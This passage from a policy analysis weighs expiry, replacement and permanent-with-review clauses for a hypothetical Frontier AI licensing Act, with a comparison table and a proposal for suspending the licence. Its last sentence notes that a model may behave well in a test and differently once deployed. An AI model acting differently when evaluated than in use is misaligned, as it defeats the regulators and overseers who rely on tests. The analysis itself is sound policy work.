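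The replacement clause does worst when the rule is not needed. It ends the law only when a successor replaces it, and Parliament has no reason to write a successor to an unnecessary rule. Parliament would have to repeal the Act outright or pass an almost empty Frontier AI Act to end the old one. The permanent version also needs a repeal, but its 2030 evaluation would at least record the evidence and give a minister an occasion to act.

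**New evidence may show that the risk was understated.** Suppose that in 2029 researchers find that models trained with a tenth of the threshold computing power can help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, and that some developers run unreleased models inside their own companies with few safeguards. The licence covers neither the smaller models nor the unreleased ones.

All three versions fail to cover the danger at first, and parliament can amend any of them. Under the expiry clause, legislators may put off the amendment until the renewal debate in 2031, two years after the warning. That debate could produce a stronger law, or it could break down over how much stronger the law should be, and then even the existing licence would lapse when the danger is clearer. The replacement clause keeps the licence in place while parliament argues, but ministers can answer every demand by promising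 a comprehensive act. The permanent version keeps the same minimum, and its evaluation comes a year after the discovery. Unless parliament acts on that evaluation, small models stay outside the law.

| Situation | Expiry clause | Replacement clause | Permanent with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement on a successor | Fails: licensing stops | Licence continues, possibly for decades | Licence continues as planned |
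| Risk overstated | Works, unless incumbents secure renewal | Fails: no way to end without a successor | Fails if parliament ignores the review |
| Risk understated | May prompt a stronger law or lose the existing one | Licence continues but misses the danger | Licence continues but misses the danger until parliament acts |

Giving the regulator the power to update the threshold would solve part of this problem. If it could change the threshold each year within the limits of a purpose clause, it could lower it in 2029 to cover the smaller models, under any of the three versions. In the overstated case, it could raise the threshold until few models needed a licence, which would provide the way out that the replacement clause lacks. It could not cover models that developers use only internally, because the Act applies to release. Nor could it prevent the lapse in 2031, because its power to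 update would expire with the Act.

The replacement clause could also provide for suspending the licensing duty. An independent evaluator would test the regulator's record against criteria in the Act, such as the share of models refused and the harm from similar models abroad. If the evaluator found the licence unnecessary, the Act would suspend the duty after six months unless parliament voted to keep it. The regulator and its testing staff would remain, so that parliament could restore the duty quickly if the evidence changed. This version avoids the clear failures in the table, but it depends on the evaluator. Developers would have a strong incentive to influence the appointment, and a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently once millions of people use it.
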